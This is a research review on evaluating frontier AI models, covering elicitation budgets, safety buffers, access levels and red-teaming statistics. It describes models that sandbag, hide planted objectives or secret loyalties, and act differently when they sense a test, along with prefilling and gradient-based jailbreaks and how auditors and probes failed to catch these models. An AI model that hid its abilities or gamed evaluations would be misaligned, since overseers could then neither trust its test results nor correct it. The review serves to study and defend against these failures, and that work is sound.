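METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a non-disclosure agreement that also gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented. In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders who see the scores therefore cannot tell how close they came to those thresholds.

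The assumptions about the attacker also did not cover one way the model could become more capable. METR notes that a biology company might retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the new weights for others to build on.

### Extending the curves

Testers' money usually runs out while attackers still have time to keep trying, so testers have to estimate what a larger budget would achieve. They measure the score at several budgets, fit a curve and extrapolate it to a larger budget. Wallace and colleagues did this with repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* in one attempt, it solves it at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the same formula applies to repeated attacks on a safeguard. Averaging this probability over all tasks gives the expected score.

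gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private machine could perhaps make that many. On a live network, so many failures would probably expose the attacker.

An estimate like this depends heavily on tasks that the model almost never solves. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of solving some task. It has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, and about a 52% chance in 367. After a dozen failures, testers can't tell this task from an impossible one, but an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts has a good chance of succeeding.

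Extending a trend over calendar time is harder, because few testers have gone back to an old model with later tools. Even a good series of results would not have predicted GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71%. Developers often hope that easier "precursor" abilities will appear before a dangerous one and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is reliable, because a single improvement might bring both at once.

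### Setting a safety buffer

The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested is a margin between the score that triggers protection and the score thought to be dangerous. One simple way to set it is:

buffer = expected yearly gain × years until the developer could act on the next test + allowance for measurement error

Subtracting the buffer from the dangerous score gives the trigger.

The numbers in this example are invented. Experts think a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. After strong elicitation, the model solves 38%. Earlier models gained about 12 points a year after release as people found better ways to use them. The next test is six months away, and adding protections after a bad result would take three more months, so the buffer has to cover nine months of expected gains, or 12 × 0.75 = 9 points. Adding 5 points for measurement error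 brings the buffer to 14 points and sets the trigger at 60 − 14 = 46%. The model scores below that, so the developer can wait for the next test.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Years to cover | Expected gain (points) | Buffer (points) | Trigger | Is 38% low enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, next test in 6 months | 0.75 | 9 | 14 | 46% | Yes |
| Hosted model, next test in 12 months | 1.25 | 15 | 20 | 40% | Barely |
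| Next test in 6 months, but gains of 25 points a year | 0.75 | 18.75 | 23.75 | 36.25% | No |
| Open-weight model, in use for 3 years | 3 | 36 | 41 | 19% | No |

For an open-weight model, a later test doesn't shorten the period the buffer has to cover, which is the whole time attackers might want to use the model. Three years is a guess at how long that is.

The yearly gain is the least reliable number in the calculation. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points at once, more than any buffer in the table. Assuming that scores rise in a straight line is also crude, since they often rise quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the top. Testing more often is a safer way to shrink the buffer than assuming a lower rate of gain.

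### When a model hides what it can do

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, distorts all of these estimates because they start from a measured score. In the invented example, a model that could solve 55% of the tasks but solved only 38% when tested would pass, although it was 5 percentage points from the danger level. Extra attempts won't reveal this if the model underperforms every time.

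Researchers test techniques for recovering hidden ability on models built to hide a known amount of it. They train a "password-locked" model to answer properly only when the prompt contains a password. The gap between its scores with and without the password measures how much ability testers should be able to recover.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several techniques on such models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability in that study, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, failed.

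Le and colleagues got much better results by changing the activations in a different way:

1. Record the activations on about 40 questions, once when the model answers honestly and once when it underperforms.
2. Take the average difference between the two as a direction *v*, and note the average honest position along it, *t*\*.
3. In a few well-chosen layers, replace the activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*. This moves it to the honest position along *v* and leaves the rest alone.

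In one small model, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state was at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the activation had moved about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose steeply, which would explain why a small push has no effect.

Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting recovered 94 to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with the password. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103%, and adding random noise, an earlier proposal, recovered at most 3%. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology, so testers may not need dangerous examples to look for a dangerous ability.

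But all of these models were built to hide something in a fairly simple way. Grafting recovered nothing from a harder kind of model, trained further so that its activations are scrambled when the password is missing, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. A direction taken from a model told to underperform also didn't unlock a model trained to underperform. Testers therefore need examples of honest behaviour from a model that sandbags in the same way as the one they are testing, which they may not have in a real case. Le and colleagues did not test sandbagging that nobody intended. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals that emerged in training.

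The same doubt applies to a related method. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, recovered suppressed answers in four models by switching off selected attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. Doing so reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly. But the models in that experiment were sandbagging because a prompt gave them an incentive to answer wrongly.

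Testers who recover a hidden ability with these techniques know that the model has it, but if they recover nothing, the model may be honest or the techniques may not suit its way of hiding abilities.

### What developers' frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, several of which concern later gains in capability.

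Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on explaining how post-training enhancements affect their assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Microsoft promised to retest models at least every six months to keep up with advances in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic said it would take widely available enhancements into account.

Seven companies again scored 10% or less on how often to test. Anthropic got full marks for setting both a time interval and an amount of added computing that would trigger a new test. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

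Barnett and Thiergart report that Anthropic's first framework and Google DeepMind's discussed a safety buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's relied on one implicitly. A company can only set a buffer if it has defined which score counts as dangerous, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on giving measurable thresholds. Most of the 12 companies' frameworks therefore lack the numbers for even the simple calculation above.

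The scores describe written commitments as of December 2025, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

### Does worst-case testing exaggerate the danger?

A developer could object that these methods combine too many pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the attacker is rich and skilled, makes hundreds of attempts, and benefits from years of progress that may never come. In the invented example, a model that solves 38% of the tasks is treated as exceeding the 60% limit once its developer wants to publish the weights. Withholding the weights has a downside, because open weights let people adapt a model, keep their data on their own machines, and build on the model in research.

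The tests can also overstate the danger. Most of the questions Wallace and colleagues used are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their measure is too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones. Barnett and Thiergart add that a well-resourced attacker may find it easier to do the harm directly than to get a model to do it, unless the model can do more than people can or automate attacks on a large scale.

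OpenAI released gpt-oss after worst-case testing, which gave it evidence in favour of release that a count of refusals could not have provided. An unnecessary delay is also easier to correct than a dangerous release, because a developer cannot recall published weights. And today's worst case may be ordinary in a few years, as techniques spread and computing gets cheaper.

OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little risk because another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology benchmarks. That is a fair point about a single release, but Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step. Developers therefore need to judge the absolute risk too.

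The objection is strongest for hosted models, because their developers can test again in a few months and add safeguards, so a buffer meant to cover several years would be excessive. The objection is much weaker for open-weight models. In both cases, a developer can publish one result for an ordinary user and another for a well-funded attacker, and state the budget and skills it assumed for each.

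## Which failures each level of model access can reveal

Even skilled, well-funded testers will miss failures that their access doesn't let them see. A developer can grant access to a model in steps, from the interface customers use to the weights and the training data, and each step exposes failures that the earlier ones hide. The order is only rough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that people who can inspect the weights and source code typically still can't see the training data.

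### Asking questions from outside

The first level of access is the programming interface that customers pay for. Testers use it to run fixed test sets and to try attacks that they write by hand, generate with another model, or reuse after success against a different model. They see the product as its users and most of its attackers see it, with the filters switched on.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that there are too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers with black-box access see only the behaviour their own prompts bring out. They may well miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they don't know what an attacker would find after getting past the filter.

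The next level of access adds higher rate limits and adjustable settings. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on commercial access may leave testers with too few attempts for a statistically significant result. If a model succeeds in half of its attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 attempts and about 3 points with 1,000.

Settings give testers more control over the form of the exchange:

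- With prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply. The model then continues from a sentence that may already agree to a request it would normally refuse.
- With text completion, the tester drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain document.
- With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something in its own replies may reveal it there.

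All of this still produces only text, and the text comes from a model whose safeguards are working.

### Removing the safeguards and reading the reasoning

Testers who can switch off the filters, or who get a helpful-only model, can ask the same question with and without each safeguard. Comparing the answers reveals knowledge that refusals had hidden, as when Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama models. It also shows how much each filter contributes. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known weaknesses.

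But a helpful-only model may still underperform, because removing refusals doesn't address wrong answers that the model could have got right.

The model's full written reasoning may show that the model worked out the right answer and then gave another, or that it misunderstood the question. Evaluators also use this reasoning as one sign that a deceptive action was deliberate. Any reasoning that the model doesn't write down stays hidden. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions.

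### Fine-tuning

Testers with fine-tuning access can train the model further to expose dormant abilities that neither prompts nor the removal of filters will reveal. If the developer also lets customers fine-tune the model, testers can find out what those customers could do with it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) suggest comparing a model's fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning, because adapting a model for a new task can accidentally weaken its safety.

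Fine-tuning still misses abilities that nobody can write examples for. Its results are also ambiguous, because a higher score may mean that the model was hiding an ability or that it learned the ability during fine-tuning.

### Looking inside the model

At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Interfaces often report these as log-probabilities. Testers can use them to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer without waiting for it to do so. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

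log *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives one particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 replies. A tester who can only read replies would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can submit that answer and get its log-probabilities back can calculate its probability from a single query. But they have to know which answer to look for, and the calculated probability doesn't include other wordings of it.

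Access to activations lets testers look for things the model never writes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to tell two states apart, such as honest and dishonest answers. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a larger set of features that people can often label, such as "criticism of government". Testers can also steer the activations and watch how the model's behaviour changes.

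Casper and colleagues give a good example of how access to a model's activations could help a tester check whether it panders to users' politics. Without that access, the tester can only collect answers and look for pandering. But if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal, that is much better evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

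With the weights, testers can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Text comes in separate tokens, so testers can't adjust it smoothly as they can the pixels of an image. They can instead start with a prompt, use the gradient to list promising token swaps, try them, keep the best and repeat. This often produces a string of gibberish that defeats the safeguards and that no person would have thought of. Tlaie and Farrell add that gradient patterns can help reveal backdoors.

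Testers can also attack a model's activations directly, without finding an input that would produce the altered activations, which makes some failures easier to find. A model that stays safe under these attacks gives stronger assurance, although most of the evidence that this robustness carries over to ordinary attacks comes from vision models.

Even with the weights, testers can't see why the model turned out as it did. They also have to interpret what they find. For example, a probe for dishonesty may be detecting something that is only correlated with dishonesty.

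### Training data, checkpoints and the planted objective

Testers with access to the training data can trace where a failure came from. Casper and colleagues recount that researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Testers can also check whether somebody planted harmful examples in the data, or whether it contains test questions that the model could have memorised. With earlier checkpoints, they can compare the model before and after a safety measure and judge whether the measure fixed the problem. To learn how people inside the company use the model, they need access to staff and internal systems.

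The best-known evidence for the value of training data comes from an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was. They could test the model's behaviour, use interpretability tools and analyse training data, though one team had no access to the data.

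Three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without data failed. This suggests that access to training data helps, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have failed for other reasons. The game may also overstate how much data helps, because the researchers had trained the objective into the model, so the data contained evidence of it. An unintended objective might leave much fainter traces.

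### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder contest, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models were large Llama models that hid their abilities by imitating a much smaller Llama model. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking tasks with tools. The other three were honest, but the red team tried to make them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it seem larger.

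The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study outputs, try prompts and examine activations, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune the models. It got no feedback on its performance between the two stages.

In the first phase, it was right about one of the five models, which is worse than guessing. It accused all three honest models and cleared Cedar, which was not honest, writing that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was right only about Oak, whose hacking score had risen by 8 points with different prompts. With fine-tuning, it was right about two models. The table shows how each method did, including two that the researchers tried only after the game.

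| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Caught a sandbagger in an easier trial game, but found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models |
| Trying many prompts | Outputs | Some honest models improved more than Cedar did |
| Probes for deception | Activations | Pointed to Cedar on many tasks, but also reacted to double negatives and failed on Oak |
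| Fine-tuning on one correct example of the same task | Fine-tuning | Restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | Recovered nothing, and most scores fell |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Weights | Best scores averaged 1.09 times the original on sandbagged tasks and 1.04 times on others, too small a difference to rely on |
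| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Activations | Found some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether they would have led to the right answer |

Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct example raised the blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the team ran out of time before it could fine-tune Oak on hacking, and it withdrew its correct accusation that Oak was sandbagging. The researchers later found that fine-tuning on one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points. Supplying Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the fine-tuning seems to have taught Oak something new as well as revealing hidden ability.

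For the same reason, removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer that fine-tunes every model on a few correct examples before measuring it doesn't need to know which models were underperforming. The paper recommends this fine-tuning for now.

The blue team should have trusted the probes more than it did. They gave clear and consistent readings on Cedar, but the team couldn't tell whether they were detecting deception or something else. The rules also stopped the red team from training its models to defeat the probes, a protection that might not exist in a real case. One blue team and ten models, counting the trial game, are too few to give a reliable detection rate for any of these methods.

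### When looking inside did not help

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent to search for hidden behaviours. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 such behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that showed it. The team then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

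The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box: text completion (58.0%), user persona sampling (53.2%) and prefilling (51.6%). In all three, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat.

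White-box tools helped on the easiest models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering the models towards honesty performed worst, at 22.3% overall. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

How much each tool helps depends on the behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion. Other models praised everything Anthropic's researchers did and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the models write the users' messages, the imagined users kept saying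 they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Most of the black-box advantage came from models that had learned from documents, and text completion is well suited to getting a model to produce text like its training documents. These results therefore don't show that black-box access is generally better. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The agent also often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming problems, close to the truth, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might learn more from the same access.

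*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found the opposite pattern. The researchers trained Qwen models to favour a particular person or organisation under certain conditions, then tested them with five black-box techniques. The auditor detected the loyalty 0% of the time unless the researchers told it whom the model favoured. Telling it what would trigger the behaviour didn't help. Petri, an agent that audits models through automated conversations, couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones either. Each result rests on 30 replies, so a single 0% result rules out only detection rates above about 10%, but the rate was 0% across all the techniques and all the trained models.

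*Pando* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It varied whether the model explained its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gave every method the same budget. With truthful explanations, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. With misleading explanations or none, gradient-based methods, which trace a decision back to the parts of the input that influenced it, did better. Most other white-box methods failed despite their access to the model's internals. On this evidence, testers need that access most when the model's explanation is wrong, and they usually can't tell in advance whether it is.

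In all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a great deal with how they planted it. Nobody knows how well the findings carry over to behaviour that arises in ordinary training.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently as a result. It undermines even an honest and well-funded test, because good behaviour in the test may not continue in real use. Sometimes the model verbalises this awareness by writing in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Developers have reported this in several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

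Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) uses two kinds of evidence to argue that testers should now assume every model is aware of being tested and that this awareness affects every black-box result.

Apollo ran an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning as it worked. When they deleted passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. o3 therefore took covert actions more often when its reasoning didn't mention a test, which is the situation that matters after release.

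The other comes from inside Anthropic, where staff studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into words. They found signs of unverbalised awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model wrote down. A later method put the unverbalised rate at 16%. When Anthropic suppressed the activations in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that are associated with being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have missed most of this.

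Apollo therefore asks for access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get an interface that does the same. It also proposes giving them whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

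The case for parity is strong, with some qualifications. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would itself receive this access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access but doesn't require activations or weights. Only the Anthropic results depend on internals, and the 6.5% and 16% figures are uncertain because the sandbagging game showed how easily a probe can raise false alarms. But outsiders can't check those figures without similar access, which is a good argument for parity even if the figures are wrong.

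### Three proposed levels of access

Developers and evaluators need a shared way to say which of these things a tester had. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets a minimum testing time and lists what the tester should be able to do with the model and what the developer should disclose about it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box interface, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines, direct access to the filters |
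| Training data | Dangerous topics included, topics and sources excluded, the model's intended behaviour, areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data connections, sampling settings | Design of the scaffold |
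| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |

Statements about a developer's own tests can be very brief. OpenAI once simply attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results.

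Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the test. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 already. These levels are different from the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which rate how much confidence an audit of a whole company can give.

Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to try to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access and describes three standards that might meet it. They match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. For AL1, they rely partly on the Code's rules on monitoring after release, which require signatories to let outsiders see the model's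 reasoning and use the version with the fewest safeguards. They think it would be odd to give less access for a full risk assessment. For AL2, they point out that companies have already offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities to some outsiders.

This is one reading of the Code, and they concede that others are possible. Meeting a level also doesn't guarantee compliance. In January 2026 they classed access to activations as beyond the state of the art, because no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. But four months later, Apollo Research asked governments to treat it as part of the state of the art for tests of whether a model could escape human control. Apollo notes that the Code already lists activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as adequate access for a developer's own evaluators.

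AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard on minimum conditions for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" instead of setting access levels, so the access required depends on what is being tested. Charnock and colleagues report that it recommends sharing, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), information about the training process and data, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. It also recommends fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what is "sufficient".

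### Is black-box access really insufficient?

Black-box access is enough for some purposes, such as proving that a failure exists. Black-box tests are also the right way to check the finished product, since attackers on a hosted model will face the same filters. They work well for finding behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversation. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion just by chatting. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts after a minor update takes little effort and will catch many faults that have come back.

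Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that people write some of the most effective attacks by hand. They also note that some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from applying white-box methods to open models and then trying the results on the closed ones. This shows how useful gradients are, but also that testers without the target's weights can sometimes use another model's.

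Critics of black-box testing are right that black-box access is not enough for a developer to claim that a failure is absent. A finite number of questions can't establish absence without further assumptions, and a model that imitates a weaker one can pass even a long test, as Cedar did.

Fine-tuning on one correct example worked best in the sandbagging game, and it requires no understanding of the model's internals, so activations and weights may not be what testers lack most. Good evidence supports giving testers helpful-only versions, raw reasoning they can edit, and fine-tuning, and a developer can provide all three without handing over the weights. Tools that read activations have had successes, including the probes on Cedar and the technique that Le and colleagues used to unlock hidden knowledge. But they also wrongly flagged honest models, failed on Oak and often misled an AI investigator.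 Testers should get activations where they have reason to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, and should confirm any findings by another method before relying on them.

A developer that grants only limited access can at least disclose that limit. Casper and colleagues want every published audit to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

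## How much time, labour and computing a test needs

Testers with all the access they want can still miss a failure because they stop too soon. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how the chance of finding it depends on the hours they put in:

P(find) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Here *t* is the number of hours worked and λ (lambda) is the average number of finds per hour. The formula comes from dividing the time into many short slices, each with the same small chance of a find. The chance of no finds in any slice is e^(−λ*t*), just as (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that *n* separate attempts all fail.

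Suppose skilled testers find a particular serious failure once in every 2,000 hours on average, so that λ = 1/2,000.

| Team | Hours of work | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One person for three weeks | 120 | 6% |
| Six people for 20 working days | 960 | 38% |
| Six people for four months | About 4,160 | 88% |
| Ten people for 15 weeks | 6,000 | 95% |

Readers need to know how many hours of work went into a test as well as how long it lasted, because a three-week test could involve 120 hours of work or 2,000.

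### What a clean result rules out

The formula also shows what testers can conclude about the rate when they find nothing. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. Testers who find nothing in *n* hours can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

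If testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, the rate could still be as high as one find per 1,000 hours, which would mean 1,000 finds in a million hours of use. Those million hours should include only time people spend trying to break the model, and most users never try. But if a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a small share of them could spend a million hours trying.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the hours and results of two large tests of filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way round the safeguards that works for many forbidden requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives hours and results for a later version of the filters. The last column below applies the rule of three, with 4.74 replacing the 3 for the challenge because it produced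 one universal jailbreak.

| Test | People | Hours | Result | Highest rate of universal jailbreaks still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, over two months | 183 | Over 3,000 | No universal jailbreak | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, one week in February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 | Four participants cleared all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak | 1 per 780 hours |
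| Next-generation filters | Not stated | Over 1,700 | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 1 per 570 hours |

The bounty, in which nobody broke the prototype, was compatible with three or four universal jailbreaks in a test as long as the challenge. Its result therefore hardly conflicts with that of the challenge, in which somebody broke the filters. The newest filters may well be the strongest, since Anthropic reports their rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts as the lowest it has measured. But 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak support a weaker claim about such jailbreaks than the earlier 3,000 hours did.

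The tests also differed, since bounty hunters had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and challengers to eight. In the challenge, an automated grader told people straight away whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. Both choices made the challenge easier than a real attack, and both raise λ.

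### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every hour of work is equally likely to find the failure, which isn't true if testers differ. Suppose half of all testers would find the failure once per 1,000 hours and the other half never would. The average is still one find per 2,000 hours. If the six people on the four-month team are chosen independently from all testers, their chance of success is about 82%. If all six think alike, so that either all of them can find it or none can, the chance drops to 49%. Adding hours from people with the same background therefore raises the chance of success less than the table suggests.

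The formula also assumes a constant rate. In Anthropic's seven-day challenge, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, so a five-day test would have missed the four participants who did so in the last two. If effort and skill had stayed the same all week, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Participants had to work their way up through the levels and probably learned as they went, and Anthropic announced prize money only on the third day.

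Some failures are also harder to find than others, and testers find the easy ones first. Suppose a model has ten failures, and testers find each of five easy ones at a rate of once per 200 hours and each of five hard ones at a rate of once per 20,000. After 1,000 hours, a team would on average have found 5.0 of the easy ones and 0.2 of the hard ones. New finds would have almost stopped, so the team could easily conclude that it was nearly done, even though about half the failures remained.

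λ also rises after the test, as people find better ways to use the released model. If the rate doubled every year (an invented figure), a test that ruled out rates above one find per 1,000 hours at release would, two years later, rule out only rates above one per 250 hours.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

When a campaign has produced plenty of finds, the testers can use the repeats to estimate how much they have missed. They sort the finds into kinds and count the kinds that turned up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

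P(next find is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total finds.

If a team logs 200 finds and 30 kinds appear only once, about 15% of further finds should be of a new kind, compared with 1% if only two kinds appear once. The estimate applies to the same people using the same methods, and a team with different skills may find something new in its first hour. It also counts trivial and catastrophic faults equally. A bounty that pays only for the first report of each flaw will distort the estimate, because people won't report duplicates.

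With no finds at all, Good–Turing gives nothing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get round this by measuring near misses. A query that fails today may still succeed once in 1,000 tries, because a language model's answers vary from one try to the next. They forecast how the worst query will look in a much larger sample:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, by sampling many answers or by using log-probabilities.
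2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each is. The highest of 1,000 queries is a one-in-1,000 query.
4. Fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of that rarity, then extend it to rarer queries. The statistics of extreme values predict a nearly straight line when ψ is large.

If *p* is the probability that the worst query works, −ln *p* therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases take it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the worst of 10,000 queries should work about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

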